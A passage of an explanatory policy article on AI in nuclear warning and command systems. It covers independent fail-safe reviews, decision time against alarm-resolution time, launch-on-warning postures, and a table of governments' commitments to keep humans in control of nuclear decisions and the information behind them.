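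A third proposal is periodic, independent review of the whole system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct these "fail-safe reviews", which examine how well nuclear systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues cite a 2022 US review as an example and want any future review to cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security.

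Odom made the argument for independence to Brzezinski after the alarms of 1980. Unlike outside researchers, reviewers with the right clearances could, for example, run the 1979 test scenario through an isolated copy of today's software, or list every component that two supposedly separate warning channels share. But few people are qualified. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A periodic review can also go out of date as soon as engineers retrain a model.

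Kimball and others put more weight on the time leaders have to decide, and want nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The 2013 model of inadvertent war by Barrett and colleagues can be used to compare their argument with the case for AI. With the model's central values for a submarine attack, leaders have 3.25 minutes to decide and an alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average to resolve, so about 40 per cent of alarms are still unresolved when time runs out.

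By the model's formula, ten more minutes for the decision would reduce that share to

e^(−13.25/3.5) ≈ 2 per cent.

Software could achieve the same result without extra decision time, but only if it cut the average time to resolve an alarm from three and a half minutes to about 50 seconds and its answers were right. The formula is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that the two camps are trying to change the same ratio, one by resolving alarms faster and the other by allowing more time to decide. More decision time has the advantage of helping with every kind of false alarm, including those that nobody has thought of.

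The main objection to ending launch on warning is still that missiles in silos may not survive if leaders wait, and AI could strengthen that fear. Su and colleagues describe how better tracking and AI-enabled conventional weapons might threaten a country's ability to retaliate, and so push it towards launch on warning. They find that states have kept such postures and seem more committed to them. A retired Chinese missile officer said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Ending launch on warning may be the most effective of these proposals, but it is also among the hardest to get governments to accept.

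### What governments have promised

Most nuclear-armed states have made some promise about human control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the wording for seven of the nine. A person is "in the loop" if a system cannot act without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if the person can only step in to stop it.

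| Commitment | Date | What people must control | Does it cover warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, joint paper | August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, but undefined |
| Presidents Biden and Xi | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence law for fiscal year 2025 | December 2024 | Human action in carrying out a president's decision | Not expressly |
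| Chinese white paper on arms control | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Yes, but not binding |
| India's foreign secretary | February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons | No |
| Trump administration's report to a treaty conference | May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes, but undefined |
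| Russia's report to the same conference | May 2026 | People play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

Pakistan has also endorsed the principle, while Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Israel or North Korea.

US policy has therefore survived a change of president, and Congress may add to the law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved new rules as part of the 2027 defence bill. A summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, says that the Senate version would ban using AI to decide a nuclear launch. Such a ban would still allow AI to shape the warning that leads to a launch. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the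 full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. Also in October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards in the final text.

The US–China statement is valuable because two rivals made it together, but little seems to have followed. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to implement or enforce human control.

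In the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, member states went further on paper, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into effect. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

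France, Britain and the United States, which opposed the resolution, had already promised in 2022 much of what it calls for. Speaking for all three in *Explanation of vote* (2025), the French delegate said that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and repeated the 2022 promise. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI. Its delegation feared "a global governance regime", as quoted by Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

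That broader resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Kimball called the talks inconclusive. The General Assembly added the use of AI in nuclear command systems to the agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026.

### Do the promises cover the information behind a decision?

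Critics say that these promises cover the decision itself but neglect what leads up to it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient".

The criticism fits the US–China statement and the US law well. It is less fair to the 2022 promise, which includes actions critical to "informing" a decision, but as Su and colleagues point out, no state has fully explained which actions count. This matters for Northrop Grumman's false-track filter. If the filter removes a doubtful track before any operator sees it, it could hide a real attack without any person taking part, which arguably breaks the promise. Displaying the track with a note keeps the promise because a person still makes the final judgment, but governments could claim that both versions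 comply.

One reply is that nobody can approve every step when there are so many events to sort. The US Defense Department's rules for autonomous weapons require "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than constant control. Under that standard, people could control a filter by setting its rules, testing it and being able to switch it off. This is reasonable for routine sorting if someone actually tests the filter.

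Another reply is that rivals will sign only short, vague promises. The policy options from the Federation of American Scientists' meeting similarly favour building norms step by step over waiting for a complete system of rules. Vagueness also protects secrets, since an enemy could learn something about how a warning system works from a precise list of the tasks people must perform. Russia has objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not define them, but that is as much a reason to define them as to drop them.

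Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle of human control for a different reason. Su and colleagues report that officials from these governments feared it would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. For that reason, a US-led declaration on military AI in 2023 left out a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems and the safeguards around them. Su and colleagues suggest talks about particular functions rather than about human control in general. Talks on autonomous weapons offer a starting point, because states in those talks have said that people need "sufficient information" about a system and its surroundings, and need to be able to interrupt it. For a warning officer, sufficient information would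 have to include which sensors were working and what they showed before any model processed the data.
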